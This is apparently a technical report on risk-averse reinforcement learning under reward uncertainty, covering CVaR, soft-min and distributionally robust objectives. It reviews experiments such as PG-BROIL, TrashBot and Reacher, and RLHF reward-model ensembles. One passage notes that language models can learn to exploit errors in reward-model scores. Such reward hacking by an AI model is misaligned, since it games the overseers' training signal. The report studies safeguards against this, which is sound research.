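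Compared with the current policy, choosing the shortcut gains 3 under the nine reward functions and loses 22 under the tenth. Its weight is therefore 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 22 = −10.75, so the update makes the shortcut less likely. A risk-neutral robot would compute 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 22 = 0.5 and make it more likely.

The formula mishandles this tie. If the robot picks σ = 7, all ten reward functions satisfy vᵢ ≤ σ. The shortcut's weight becomes 2.75, and an update meant to be cautious favours the shortcut. A correct gradient would split the probability at σ, as the definition of CVaR does. When all the returns differ, the formula overcounts at most one reward function. Larger errors occur only when several reward functions give a policy the same return, as they do when the policy avoids the uncertain terrain entirely.

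### Tests with a given distribution

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over reward functions instead of having it learn one. In the point-mass task, a simulated robot moves across a plane towards a goal and pays a cost that depends on its distance from the goal. Each step in a grey region also adds an uncertain amount b:

| Value of b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
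| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The printed reward equation subtracts b, but the text describes the region as favourable on average, with a small chance of being highly unfavourable. That description is correct only if b is a bonus with a mean of +5, so this report treats it as one.

The experiment used α = 0.96. The value −500 has a probability of 5 per cent, which is more than the 4 per cent tail, so CVaR equals the worst case here. Under the combined objective, a step in the region is worth 5λ − 500(1 − λ), which is negative for any λ below about 0.99. The robot may still cross the region if going around it would reduce the objective more.

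At high values of λ, the robot drove straight through the region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path and avoided it almost entirely. The expected return fell and the CVaR rose as λ decreased, except at the lowest setting.

Two other tasks showed the same trend. In a version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward was the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. The left side of the track was better on average, but the middle was safer. In the Reacher task, a robot arm could pass through a region with an 80 per cent chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 2. The arm entered this region less often as λ fell.

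### Learning from a few preferences

The next experiments used learned posteriors. In TrashBot, a robot was meant to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It received three pairwise preferences between demonstrations and inferred weights for three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up rubbish. In the second Reacher experiment, the robot received five preferences between demonstrations that never entered the uncertain region. During training and testing, that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target.

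The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 test episodes per trained policy, with ten training runs for TrashBot and three for Reacher. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL trains a policy to behave like the demonstrator, and RAIL adds CVaR over chance events to GAIL. These three methods used only the better demonstration of each pair.

| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
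|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

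The agent in the row for the mean reward function is the most useful comparison because it inferred its rewards from the same preferences by the same Bayesian method and differed only in being risk-neutral.

In TrashBot, PG-BROIL collected about five times as much rubbish as the risk-neutral agent, but caution may not fully explain the difference. The mean reward function assigned about equal value to rubbish and the white area. Since new rubbish appears only in the white area, a fully trained risk-neutral policy should still collect as much as it can. The risk-neutral agent's low score suggests that its training stalled once the robot had learned to stay in the white area. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white area, so PG-BROIL's objective may have been easier to train on. A separate comparison in the appendix gives a less clear-cut result for PG-BROIL, with 9.2 ± 2.2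 pieces collected and 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the grey area.

Reacher is a clearer test of caution. The preferences contained no information about the uncertain region, so its sampled weights ranged from −1 to 1. Their mean was positive, so the risk-neutral agent often entered the region. PG-BROIL mostly stayed out and spent about as long at the target as the risk-neutral agent did. Javed and colleagues kept only 20 posterior samples, so the sign of the mean was probably due to chance, and a slightly negative mean would have made the risk-neutral agent avoid the region too.

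In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL learned from three preferences and scored 23.9 ± 13.5 (hits landed minus hits received), while the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The risk-neutral agent stayed close to its opponent to land hits and ignored the risk of being hit.

These results show that PG-BROIL can work with continuous control and unknown transitions, but Reacher and Boxing had only three training runs each. The reward functions were also simple, with only two or three yes-or-no features, and the published results use a favourable λ for each task.

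### Instability at high caution

In the point-mass task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had both a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. A perfect optimiser would have reached the highest possible CVaR at λ = 0, so training failed to maximise its objective. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is that the gradient changes abruptly when a reward function enters or leaves the tail.

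In the yard with gravel and turf, such a switch can make the robot keep overshooting the best policy, which is to toss a coin. If the robot favours gravel even slightly, the tail contains the reward function under which gravel is fragile, and the gradient pushes the robot towards turf. Once it favours turf, the gradient reverses, without having shrunk as the policy neared the coin toss. However, a trial with entropic risk, which has no abrupt switch, gave similar results.

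A second likely cause is that the gradient comes from very few reward functions. In the point-mass task at λ = 0, the robot trains almost entirely on b = −500, so each accidental step into the grey region changes a run's score by 500, and a few such runs can dominate an update. With a learned posterior of 20 samples and α = 0.95, the tail contains one sample. That sample has 24 per cent of the total weight at the λ = 0.8 used for TrashBot. It would have all the weight at λ = 0, so a different draw from the posterior could train a very different policy.

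Tangri and Calliess (2026) show in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the variance of a CVaR gradient estimate, relative to the squared size of the true gradient, scales as 1/(qM), where q is the tail share and M the number of trajectories. Halving the tail share therefore doubles the number of trajectories needed for the same relative accuracy. By the same reasoning, with 20 independently sampled reward functions and a 5 per cent tail, the sampling error is of the same order as the gradient itself.

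### Newer methods and whether they transfer

Most research on CVaR policy gradients assumes a known reward function, so the tail consists of unlucky trajectories. Risk-averse training of language models usually works this way too. For example, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that averages over the share of responses that one learned reward model scores lowest. If the reward model overrates a harmful response, that response won't be in the tail.

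The standard method for a known reward updates the policy using only the worst trajectories in each batch. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that with a 5 per cent tail, it discards 95 per cent of them. It learns nothing from trajectories that went well, and its gradient vanishes if all the trajectories in the tail have the same return. PG-BROIL largely avoids this waste because it averages over trajectories before finding the tail, so each reward function in the tail scores every trajectory, good or bad.

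Remedies for wasted trajectories therefore do little for PG-BROIL. Mead and colleagues keep all the trajectories and reduce any return above a cap to the cap. They proved that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the best policy's VaR, and they estimate that VaR during training. With an unknown reward, the cap would apply to the average returns vᵢ. Reward functions with vᵢ above the cap would still contribute nothing to the gradient, because a small change in the policy would leave their capped returns unchanged.

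*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient that raises the low quantiles of the return and uses all the trajectories. In the paper's maze experiment, each update used 20 trajectories and a 10 per cent tail, so only two trajectories determined the ordinary CVaR gradient, and training with that gradient alone failed to produce a reasonable policy. The combined method quickly learned to take the safe path. It keeps a running total of the rewards received so far to decide which quantile matters next. An agent that is uncertain about its reward function has no such total, so the method doesn't transfer directly.

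Gradually increasing caution is easier to transfer to PG-BROIL. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) studies when to exercise a financial option. Training with the ordinary CVaR gradient collapsed in up to three of ten runs, producing policies that stopped almost immediately. Jeong and Hong's method initially averages over all outcomes, then gradually narrows the average to the worst 20 per cent. It achieved the highest average CVaR in all 24 main tests, though its lead over Luo and Delage's method was statistically significant in only five. PG-BROIL could likewise start with a low α and raise it, but Mead and colleagues warn that such a schedule can leave the agent stuck near the risk-neutral policy when the cautious one is very different.

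Tangri and Calliess bound the probability of a large loss using only the loss's mean and variance, which they estimate from every trajectory rather than just those in the tail. Applied to returns across a reward posterior, the same calculation gives the penalty of √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations that Nguyen and colleagues derived. The bound is very conservative. In one simulated walking task, up to 2 per cent of runs were allowed a large loss, but the trained policy had one in only 0.2 per cent of runs and earned less than half the reward of a rival that had one in 3 per cent. Like Liampas's variance penalty, this penalty can also lead to choosing a policy that is worse than another under every reward function.

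Some methods already average over the worst of several sampled models. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) applies such a method to environments where the agent may never get an accurate estimate of the reward in unfamiliar states. It samples N reward models and improves the policy's average performance under the k worst, using an algorithm from game theory instead of a policy gradient. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) uses a policy gradient with the same extra weight of 1/(1 − α) in the tail, but its posterior is over transition probabilities. With only five observations on Frozen Lake, a small grid task, its method had an average loss of 32.9 at α = 0.9 and 33.9 when risk-neutral, compared with 37.1 for planning with the single most likely model. The best possible loss was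 32.5.

Their gradient derivation should carry over to unknown rewards, since it needs only a loss that depends on the policy and an unknown parameter. They prove that the gradient approaches zero as the numbers of iterations and posterior samples grow, which ensures only that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help. Their stronger result, convergence to the best policy for the true environment, requires the posterior to converge to that environment as data accumulate, but a reward posterior may never converge to the true reward, even with unlimited demonstrations.

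## Averaging with extra weight on low returns: soft-min and entropic risk

CVaR gives no weight to reward functions in the posterior under which the policy's return is above a cutoff. That cutoff caused the ties and sudden reversals in PG-BROIL's gradient. The soft-min, which finance calls entropic risk, averages over all the candidate reward functions, and the weight on each one rises smoothly as the policy's return under it falls.

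### Definition and limits

Let X be a policy's return, which varies over the posterior. Its soft-min at temperature τ > 0 is

m_τ(X) = −τ log E[ exp(−X/τ) ]

The exponential turns low returns into large numbers, so they count for more in the average. The logarithm and the factor −τ convert the result back into units of reward, so a policy that returns 4 under every reward function has a soft-min of 4. For the delivery robot's shortcut at τ = 24, the average is 0.9 × exp(−10/24) + 0.1 × exp(40/24) = 1.123. The soft-min is therefore −24 × log 1.123 = −2.8, between the minimum of −40 and the mean of 5.

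When τ is much larger than the returns, the soft-min is close to the mean return E[X]. In that case exp(−X/τ) is approximately 1 − X/τ, so its average is approximately 1 − E[X]/τ. The logarithm of that average is approximately −E[X]/τ, and multiplying by −τ gives E[X].

For small τ, take N equally weighted samples with lowest return x_min. The largest of the N exponentials is exp(−x_min/τ), so their average is at most this number and at least 1/N of it. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ gives

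x_min ≤ m_τ(X) ≤ x_min + τ log N

The gap closes as τ approaches zero, so the soft-min approaches the minimum. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, give the corresponding argument for a smooth approximation to the maximum. If the samples have unequal weights, log(1/p) replaces log N, where p is the probability of the worst reward function.

The upper bound also limits how much gains can offset a loss. The shortcut returns −40 under the tenth reward function, so at τ = 10 its soft-min cannot exceed −40 + 10 × log 10, or about −17, however much it returns under the other nine.

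### An adversary who pays to shift the posterior

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple game. Suppose an adversary can replace the posterior P with any other distribution Q over the same reward functions. The adversary wants to lower the policy's expected return, but pays τ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

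This is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If xᵢ is the return under the i-th reward function, the soft-min is the value of the game:

m_τ(X) = min over Q of { Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ + τ KL(Q‖P) }

To prove this, write C for E[exp(−X/τ)] and consider the distribution

qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/τ) / C

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives xᵢ = τ log(pᵢ/qᵢ*) − τ log C. Substituting this into the expression in braces gives τ KL(Q‖Q*) − τ log C. The first term is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the adversary's best choice is Q*, which leaves −τ log C, the soft-min.

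The adversary therefore multiplies each probability by exp(−xᵢ/τ) and rescales. For the shortcut at τ = 24, this raises the tenth reward function's probability from 0.10 to 0.47. The expected return falls from 5 to −13.6, and adding the adversary's penalty of 10.8 gives the −2.8 found above. For the careful shortcut, whose returns vary less, the same probability rises only to 0.17, and for the detour the probabilities don't change. In CVaR, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to 1/(1 − α) without penalty but cannot exceed that factor.

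Three properties follow from the game. The soft-min is concave in the policy's occupancy u, as CVaR is, because the expression in braces is linear in u for a fixed Q, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The soft-min never falls as τ rises, because a higher τ increases the penalty on every shift away from the posterior. Like CVaR, the soft-min cannot account for a reward function that is missing from the samples, because the penalty for giving weight to a reward function outside the posterior is infinite.

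### Mean, variance and skewness

Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/τ gives

m_τ(X) = mean − variance/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …

where κ₃, the third cumulant, is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative when the long tail of the distribution is on the low side.

As the temperature τ rises, the robot switches from the detour to the careful shortcut, and then to the shortcut. The exact switching temperatures are the solutions of equations such as 0.9e^(−6/τ) + 0.1e^(9/τ) = e^(−4/τ), which holds when the careful shortcut and the detour have the same soft-min. An approximation that uses only the mean and variance puts the second switch where the shortcut's extra half point of mean return equals its extra variance penalty, (225 − 20.25)/(2τ).

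| Switch | Exact τ | Mean and variance only | With the third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour to careful shortcut | 23.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| Careful shortcut to shortcut | 218.6 | 204.8 | 218.1 |

Skewness accounts for nearly all of the gap. The variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, but both shortcuts have a rare, large loss and no matching gain. Their third cumulants are −9,000 and −243, which lowers their soft-min below the estimate from the mean and variance. At τ = 210, a robot that used only the mean and variance would take the shortcut, while one that used the exact rule would still take the careful shortcut.

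If the posterior over rewards is normal, all cumulants after the second are zero, and the soft-min is exactly

u · r̄ − uᵀΣu/(2τ)

Maximising this under the flow constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The objective subtracts a multiple of the variance, rather than of the standard deviation as in Delage and Mannor's percentile formula, so doubling the agent's exposure to an uncertain reward quadruples the penalty. In the earlier choice between action A (mean 10, standard deviation 8) and action B (mean 7, standard deviation 2), each action scores 6.8 at τ = 10, while taking each half the time scores 7.65.

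For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sampled minimum used in inverse reward design keeps falling as the number of samples grows, while the soft-min at τ = 1 converges to −0.5. The soft-min therefore has the advantage that drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate without making the agent more cautious.

### Three ensemble rules as special cases

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the language model's responses. The language model can learn to exploit errors in these scores. Some developers therefore train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

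*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, which had looked like separate heuristics, from the soft-min. The soft-min approaches the mean at large τ, where the penalty keeps the adversary from shifting any weight, and the minimum at small τ. The variance penalty, with a coefficient of 1/(2τ), comes from keeping the first two terms of the soft-min's expansion, and is exact if the scores are normally distributed. The paper clarifies what each rule assumes, but it has no training experiments to show which works best. Using the variance penalty, for instance, assumes that disagreement above the mean is as worrying as disagreement below it.

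Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that favors responses with uncertain rewards. It treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, after shifting the rewards so that none is positive. Averaging this probability over the unknown r gives an effective reward of τ log E[exp(r/τ)], which is never lower than the mean. Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward therefore isn't enough to produce caution, which in the soft-min comes from assuming an adversary.

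They warn that the variance penalty can give badly wrong scores at low temperatures. In their example, eight of ten reward models give a response a high score and two give it a low one. As τ falls, the penalised score drops below the lowest of the ten scores, although no weighted average of them could be that low. Similarly, the shortcut's penalised score falls below its worst return, −40, when τ is less than 2.5. At τ = 2 the score is 5 − 225/4 = −51.25. A robot using this score would prefer a route that returned −40 under every reward function, although the shortcut never does worse than −40 and usually returns 10. This is the same failure of monotonicity that affected Liampas's planner. The exact soft-min of the shortcut is about −35.4, which ranks it correctly above the other route.

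Despite the warning, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. They argue that a few models give poor estimates of the higher cumulants (even the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models) and that a single low score can dominate the exact formula when τ is small. But a single low score can also dominate the variance penalty. Suppose four models score a response at 0, the fifth scores it at −10, and τ = 1. The exact formula gives −8.4 and the variance penalty gives −12. If the fifth score is −20, they give −18.4 and −44.

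The exact formula always stays between the lowest score and the mean, but in small samples it is too high on average, because a few draws usually miss the rare low values. If scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true soft-min at τ = 0.25 is −2. The lowest of five draws averages −1.16, so the exact formula's average can't be lower than that, while the variance penalty's average is close to −2. The recommendation is therefore sound when scores are close to normal, but risky when one or two models in the ensemble give much lower scores than the rest.

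### Experiments under uncertainty about the model

The soft-min has had fewer tests than CVaR, and several of them concern unknown transitions. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used an exponential utility, so their epistemic objective is the soft-min of the expected return over a posterior on MDPs. Their policy gradient weights each sampled MDP in proportion to exp(−return/τ).

In gridworld tests of a version based on dynamic programming, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically on average over about 100 runs. Both kept learning about the environment, which reduced the uncertainty that made them behave differently. In an option-pricing task, the agent with τ = 1,000 was overly cautious, while those with τ = 100 and τ = 10 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. According to the formula, a larger τ should make the agent less cautious. Noisy training may explain the discrepancy,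 since Eriksson and Dimitrakakis name the variance of their gradient as one of the problems they most need to solve.

The agent estimates the return in each MDP from a limited number of runs, and the soft-min penalizes random variation between these runs as if it were uncertainty about the MDP. With M runs per MDP whose returns have variance s², the estimated soft-min is too low by about s²/(2Mτ). At a low temperature τ, the agent therefore needs many runs per MDP to avoid becoming averse to chance events that the epistemic objective is meant to exclude.

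Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, use the soft-min as a constraint instead. Their agent maximises its expected return over a posterior on transition models, provided that the soft-min stays above a threshold. This keeps the agent interested in gains once it is safe enough. (The printed gradient has a minus sign where the constraint requires a plus. As printed, it would reduce the weight of the models under which the policy does badly, so it is probably a misprint.)

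In their first test, an agent chose among three assets with τ ≈ 1.1 and a threshold of 1:

| Asset | Distribution of returns | Mean | Soft-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Second | Normal, standard deviation 6 | 4 | −12.2 |
| Third | Pareto, never below 1, long upper tail | 3 | 1.7 |

The risk-neutral agent favoured the second asset, and the constrained agent chose the third, the only one that meets the threshold. The third asset has infinite variance, so an agent that penalised variance would reject it, even though its worst return is better than the first asset's average. The soft-min gives it a sensible score because all of the spread is in its high returns.

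Russel and colleagues also tested the method on a cart-pole task with deterministic but unknown dynamics. A conventional risk-averse agent, which guards only against chance events, had returns as variable as a risk-neutral agent's. The constrained agent reduced the variance by more than half and kept almost the same expected return.

### A smoother gradient for reward uncertainty

The most direct test with unknown rewards is in the appendix to the PG-BROIL paper. Javed and colleagues replaced CVaR with the soft-min, so each reward function rᵢ, under which the current policy returns vᵢ, has the weight

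pᵢ [ λ + (1 − λ) exp(−vᵢ/τ) / E[exp(−v/τ)] ]

This formula has no ties to resolve. In the earlier example, where the robot took the shortcut half the time, the sign of the CVaR update depended on which of two equally good targets the update used. With the soft-min at τ = 24 and λ = 0.5, the tenth reward function has a weight of 0.17, and the weighted sum for the shortcut is 0.83 × 3 − 0.17 × 22 = −1.2. The update therefore correctly makes the shortcut less likely.

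The soft-min's gradient also shrinks near the best policy. In the yard with gravel and turf, the slope of the minimum return stays at 50 right up to the best policy, an even coin toss between the two. When the robot chooses gravel 51 per cent of the time, the slope of the soft-min is about 1 at τ = 24 but almost 50 at τ = 0.1. Gao and Pavel show that 1/τ determines how quickly such weights can change, so most of the smoothness disappears when τ is small enough to bring the agent close to maximin.

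In practice, soft-min and CVaR performed about equally well. On CartPole, the trade-off between expected return and robustness was similar. On TrashBot, the best results came at λ = 0.7 instead of 0.8. In the point-mass task, robots trained with the soft-min at λ = 0 and 0.2 cut through the edge of the grey region, which the CVaR-trained robots avoided entirely. These results give no sign that the smoother gradient improved training, but the comparison is loose because the chosen τ and α may not have represented the same degree of caution.

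### Soft maximin over several known objectives

The same mathematics can balance objectives that all matter. In Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, the agent receives a separate reward for each of two or three objectives. One existing rule, MORE, sums −exp(−xᵢ) over the objectives, which ranks outcomes exactly as the soft-min does at τ = 1 with equal weights.

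In a reward posterior, however, the weights are probabilities. At most one candidate is the true reward function, and evidence can eliminate the rest. When the objectives are all known to matter, the weights represent priorities instead, and a low score on one objective is a real loss that no evidence can remove.

MORE flattens out for large gains, so Smith and colleagues proposed SFELLA, which uses 1 − exp(−x) for losses and log(x + 1) for gains. In one experiment, agents collected food, water and gold. When a visit to the gold tile was worth 16 times as much as a visit to the food tile, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and the MORE agent spent 40. The MORE agent had visited it more often when the gold was worth less. This happened because the soft-min's upper bound limits how much a large gain on one objective can contribute.

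The other experiments gave each agent a main task and a penalty for side effects. The comparison method, a thresholded rule, prioritizes the side-effect objective until that objective reaches a set level. SFELLA scored higher than this rule during learning in three of four small grids. ELA, a version of the soft-min that ranks outcomes exactly as MORE does, beat it in only one.

In the fourth grid, Sokoban, the agent must move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck. After training, SFELLA scored 4.4 and the thresholded rule scored 40. Multiplying the side-effect penalty by ten raised SFELLA's score to 40 as well. The functions suit inputs between about −3 and 3, and Smith and colleagues suggest calibrating each objective's scale, though they did not try it. A plain sum of the objectives also failed in Sokoban and needed a penalty 100 times larger to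 succeed, so the exponential was not the only source of sensitivity to scale.

They also expect that with many objectives, almost any action will do badly on at least one, so a cautious agent may prefer to do nothing. They propose that the agent ask a person when no other usable plan exists and the cautious rule rejects an action that maximizing a simple sum of the objectives would have selected. An agent with a reward posterior could decide when to ask in the same way, by comparing its soft-min choice with its mean-return choice.

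### Dependence on the units of reward

Russel and colleagues acknowledge that entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, one of the four properties of a coherent measure. Multiplying every reward by a constant c gives

m_τ(cX) = c · m_{τ/c}(X)

so the agent behaves as if its temperature had been divided by c. At τ = 100 the delivery robot takes the careful shortcut. If its designer expresses all rewards in units a tenth as large, the returns become ten times as big, the switches move to about 239 and 2,186, and the same τ now leads to the detour. The mean, VaR and CVaR would give the same choice in both cases.

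Changing the units of reward is not a problem in principle, because τ is itself an amount of reward and should be converted along with everything else. But the scale of returns can also change unintentionally. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total occupancy by ten, and with it the return from a constant reward. Javed and colleagues used τ = 1,000 for CartPole and τ = 1 for TrashBot, so a temperature that suits one task gives little guidance for another.

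Learned rewards make the problem worse because their scale is partly a convention. The likelihood in Bayesian IRL depends only on the product of the reward and the confidence parameter β, so doubling one and halving the other fits the demonstrations equally well. A designer who chooses τ without considering β therefore doesn't know how cautious the agent will be.

Soft-min's dependence on scale can be useful when the units of return are meaningful. If all the robot's returns were divided by 100, a soft-min robot at τ = 24 would take the shortcut, as a risk-neutral one would. CVaR at α = 0.9 would still require the detour. Many people would accept small gambles but refuse large ones with the same odds, and a positively homogeneous rule such as CVaR cannot represent that attitude.

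### Heavy tails

The second and more serious criticism is that the soft-min is finite only if E[exp(−X/τ)] is finite, which requires the probability of large losses to fall off fast enough. If a policy's cost follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, its soft-min is τ log(1 − 10/τ), which equals −13.9 at τ = 20 and −26.4 at τ = 11. At τ = 10 or below, it is minus infinity. A policy that incurred the same cost twice as often would need τ above 20 for its soft-min to be finite. The gamma-distributed costs in Brown and colleagues' machine-replacement problem have tails of this kind.

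If the loss has a still heavier tail, such as that of a Student's t-distribution, the soft-min is minus infinity at every temperature. Every policy exposed to such a loss then gets the same score, however small or large the exposure. CVaR is finite whenever the loss has a finite mean, and Hahami and colleagues recommend using it instead when tails are heavy. For the exponential cost, CVaR is about −56 at α = 0.99.

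Sampling hides this failure, because an average of finitely many exponentials is always finite. For the exponential cost at τ = 5, where the true soft-min is minus infinity, a typical estimate falls by about 5 log 100, or 23, when the number of samples rises from 100 to 10,000. The sample size then sets the agent's level of caution, as it does with the sampled minimum. A designer can check for this by drawing more samples and seeing whether the score settles.

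The exponential average always converges if the returns are bounded. Brown and Niekum's limit on the feature weights guarantees this when the features are also bounded and rewards are discounted. At a low temperature, though, the accuracy of the average still depends on a few rare samples.

### Whether a smoothed minimum needs its own justification

In the post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong objects that anyone who proposes a minimum-based rule should have a reason to expect it to work better than a weighted average, and can then use that reason to improve the average. He mentions a smoothed minimum only in passing, but the objection applies to it too.

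In his example, an agent knows which variables might matter but not which ones do. Some variables add value steadily, some are necessary for anything else to have value, and some are disastrous if they become negative. Even if only one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary, an agent that maximises the minimum over all the possibilities must treat every variable as necessary. If one is already negative, the agent will give up almost all other value for a tiny chance of restoring it.

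The soft-min avoids the worst of this problem because it accounts for probabilities. With a trillion trillion equally likely candidates, log N is about 55, so a loss under just one of them has little effect unless it approaches 55τ. At a moderate temperature, the soft-min agent would ignore most of the remote possibilities that paralyse an agent using the minimum.

Using the soft-min still requires a reason. Maximising it is the same as maximising the average of −exp(−return/τ), so it is already a weighted average of transformed reward functions. Armstrong's average contains the same exponential, since a disastrous variable v contributes −e^(−v). He applies it only to variables for which large negative values are disastrous, while the soft-min applies it to the whole return. For the delivery robot, applying it to the whole return is reasonable if the tenth reward function's penalty was extrapolated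 from minor scuffs and the true harm from damage could rise much faster. If the penalty already reflects that harm, the exponential counts it twice.

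## Optimising against a set of distributions over rewards

A reward posterior is itself an estimate. Its probabilities depend on a prior, a model of how people choose and a limited number of samples, and any of these could be wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) therefore looks for a policy that does well under every distribution Q in an ambiguity set 𝒰 around the posterior P:

maximise over π: min over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ρ(π, r)]

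Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the same form but leaves the set to the decision-maker's judgement. DRO usually defines the set as the distributions Q within a chosen radius of P.

### Coherent scores as worst cases

Optimising against a set of distributions largely coincides, mathematically, with aversion to a bad tail. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) discusses the classical theorem that, for a posterior held as samples, a score is coherent if and only if it is the lowest expected return over some closed, convex set of distributions on those samples. Each coherent score has only one such set, called its risk envelope.

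One direction of the proof, that the lowest value of E_Q[X] over a set of distributions is a coherent score, is short. Call this lowest value v(X). Raising X under some reward functions can't lower any of the expectations, so v is monotone. Adding a constant to X adds it to every expectation, and multiplying X by a positive constant multiplies every expectation by it, so v changes in the same way. v is also superadditive, because v(X + Y) uses the same distribution for X and Y, while v(X) + v(Y) allows a different one for each and so can't be larger. The other direction, that every coherent score is the lowest expectation over some set of distributions, needs convex analysis.

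The envelope of the mean contains only P, and the envelope of the minimum contains every distribution over the candidate reward functions. Value at risk and the variance penalty have no envelope because they aren't coherent, so we can't defend either as caution about the posterior's probabilities.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) concludes that DRO problems have risk-averse equivalents under mild conditions. Someone who trusts the posterior but dislikes its bad tail can therefore choose the same policy as someone who is risk-neutral but doubts the posterior. The double-counting objection applies only to the first person. The second adds no risk aversion, so she can use CVaR even if the rewards already reflect her attitude to gambles.

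### CVaR as bounded reweighting

The envelope of CVaR contains every distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α):

0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − α), with the qᵢ adding up to 1

An adversary limited to this set puts as much probability as it can on the reward function with the lowest return, then on the next lowest, and so on. It gives each one 1/(1 − α) times its original probability, so the total reaches 1 once the adversary has covered a share 1 − α of the posterior. The expected return under Q is then the average return over that worst share, which is CVaR.

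Ang and colleagues prove the same result from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Let mᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ be the factor applied to each probability. These factors average 1 under P, so for any target σ,

E_Q[X] = σ − E[m(σ − X)] ≥ σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α)

The inequality holds because σ − X is at most (σ − X)₊ and m is at most 1/(1 − α). The highest value of the right-hand side is CVaR, so the expected return is at least CVaR under every allowed distribution, and it equals CVaR under the distribution described above.

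In the delivery robot's yard at α = 0.8, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to five, so it raises the probability of the tenth reward function from 0.1 to 0.5. The shortcut's expected return becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, which is the CVaR found earlier. The careful shortcut's expected return is −1.5 and the detour's is 4.

The level α also sets the largest factor, 1/(1 − α), by which the posterior is allowed to understate a probability. If the robot's designer thinks the posterior could understate a probability by a factor of at most 1.3, the matching level is α = 1 − 1/1.3, or about 0.23. The tenth reward function could then have a probability of up to 0.13, and the robot takes the careful shortcut. At α = 0.9, the factor is ten.

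The BROIL objective is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Ang and colleagues show that the envelope of a weighted average of coherent scores is the same weighted average of their envelopes. For BROIL, the factors lie between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α), so the adversary can't reduce any reward function's probability to zero. With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.9, it can raise the tenth reward function's probability only to 0.19.

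### Bounded, KL and Wasserstein sets

A second common set, the KL ball, contains every Q whose KL divergence from P is at most a radius ε. The soft-min penalises the adversary for divergence instead of limiting it, but the two are closely related, because the worst expected return in the ball is the highest value of m_τ(X) − τε over all temperatures τ. The adversary again tilts the posterior exponentially, and the radius determines the temperature.

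Bounded reweighting and the KL ball differ most in how they treat rare candidates. Raising the tenth reward function's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 requires a KL radius of about 0.51. In a ball of that size, the adversary could raise a candidate's probability from 0.001 to about 0.13, while bounded reweighting at α = 0.8 would allow at most 0.005. A KL ball is therefore the more cautious choice if the posterior might badly understate the probability of a rare candidate.

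Neither set can give weight to a reward function that the posterior leaves out, so CVaR and the soft-min cannot account for one. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this restriction as a well-known shortcoming of KL balls.

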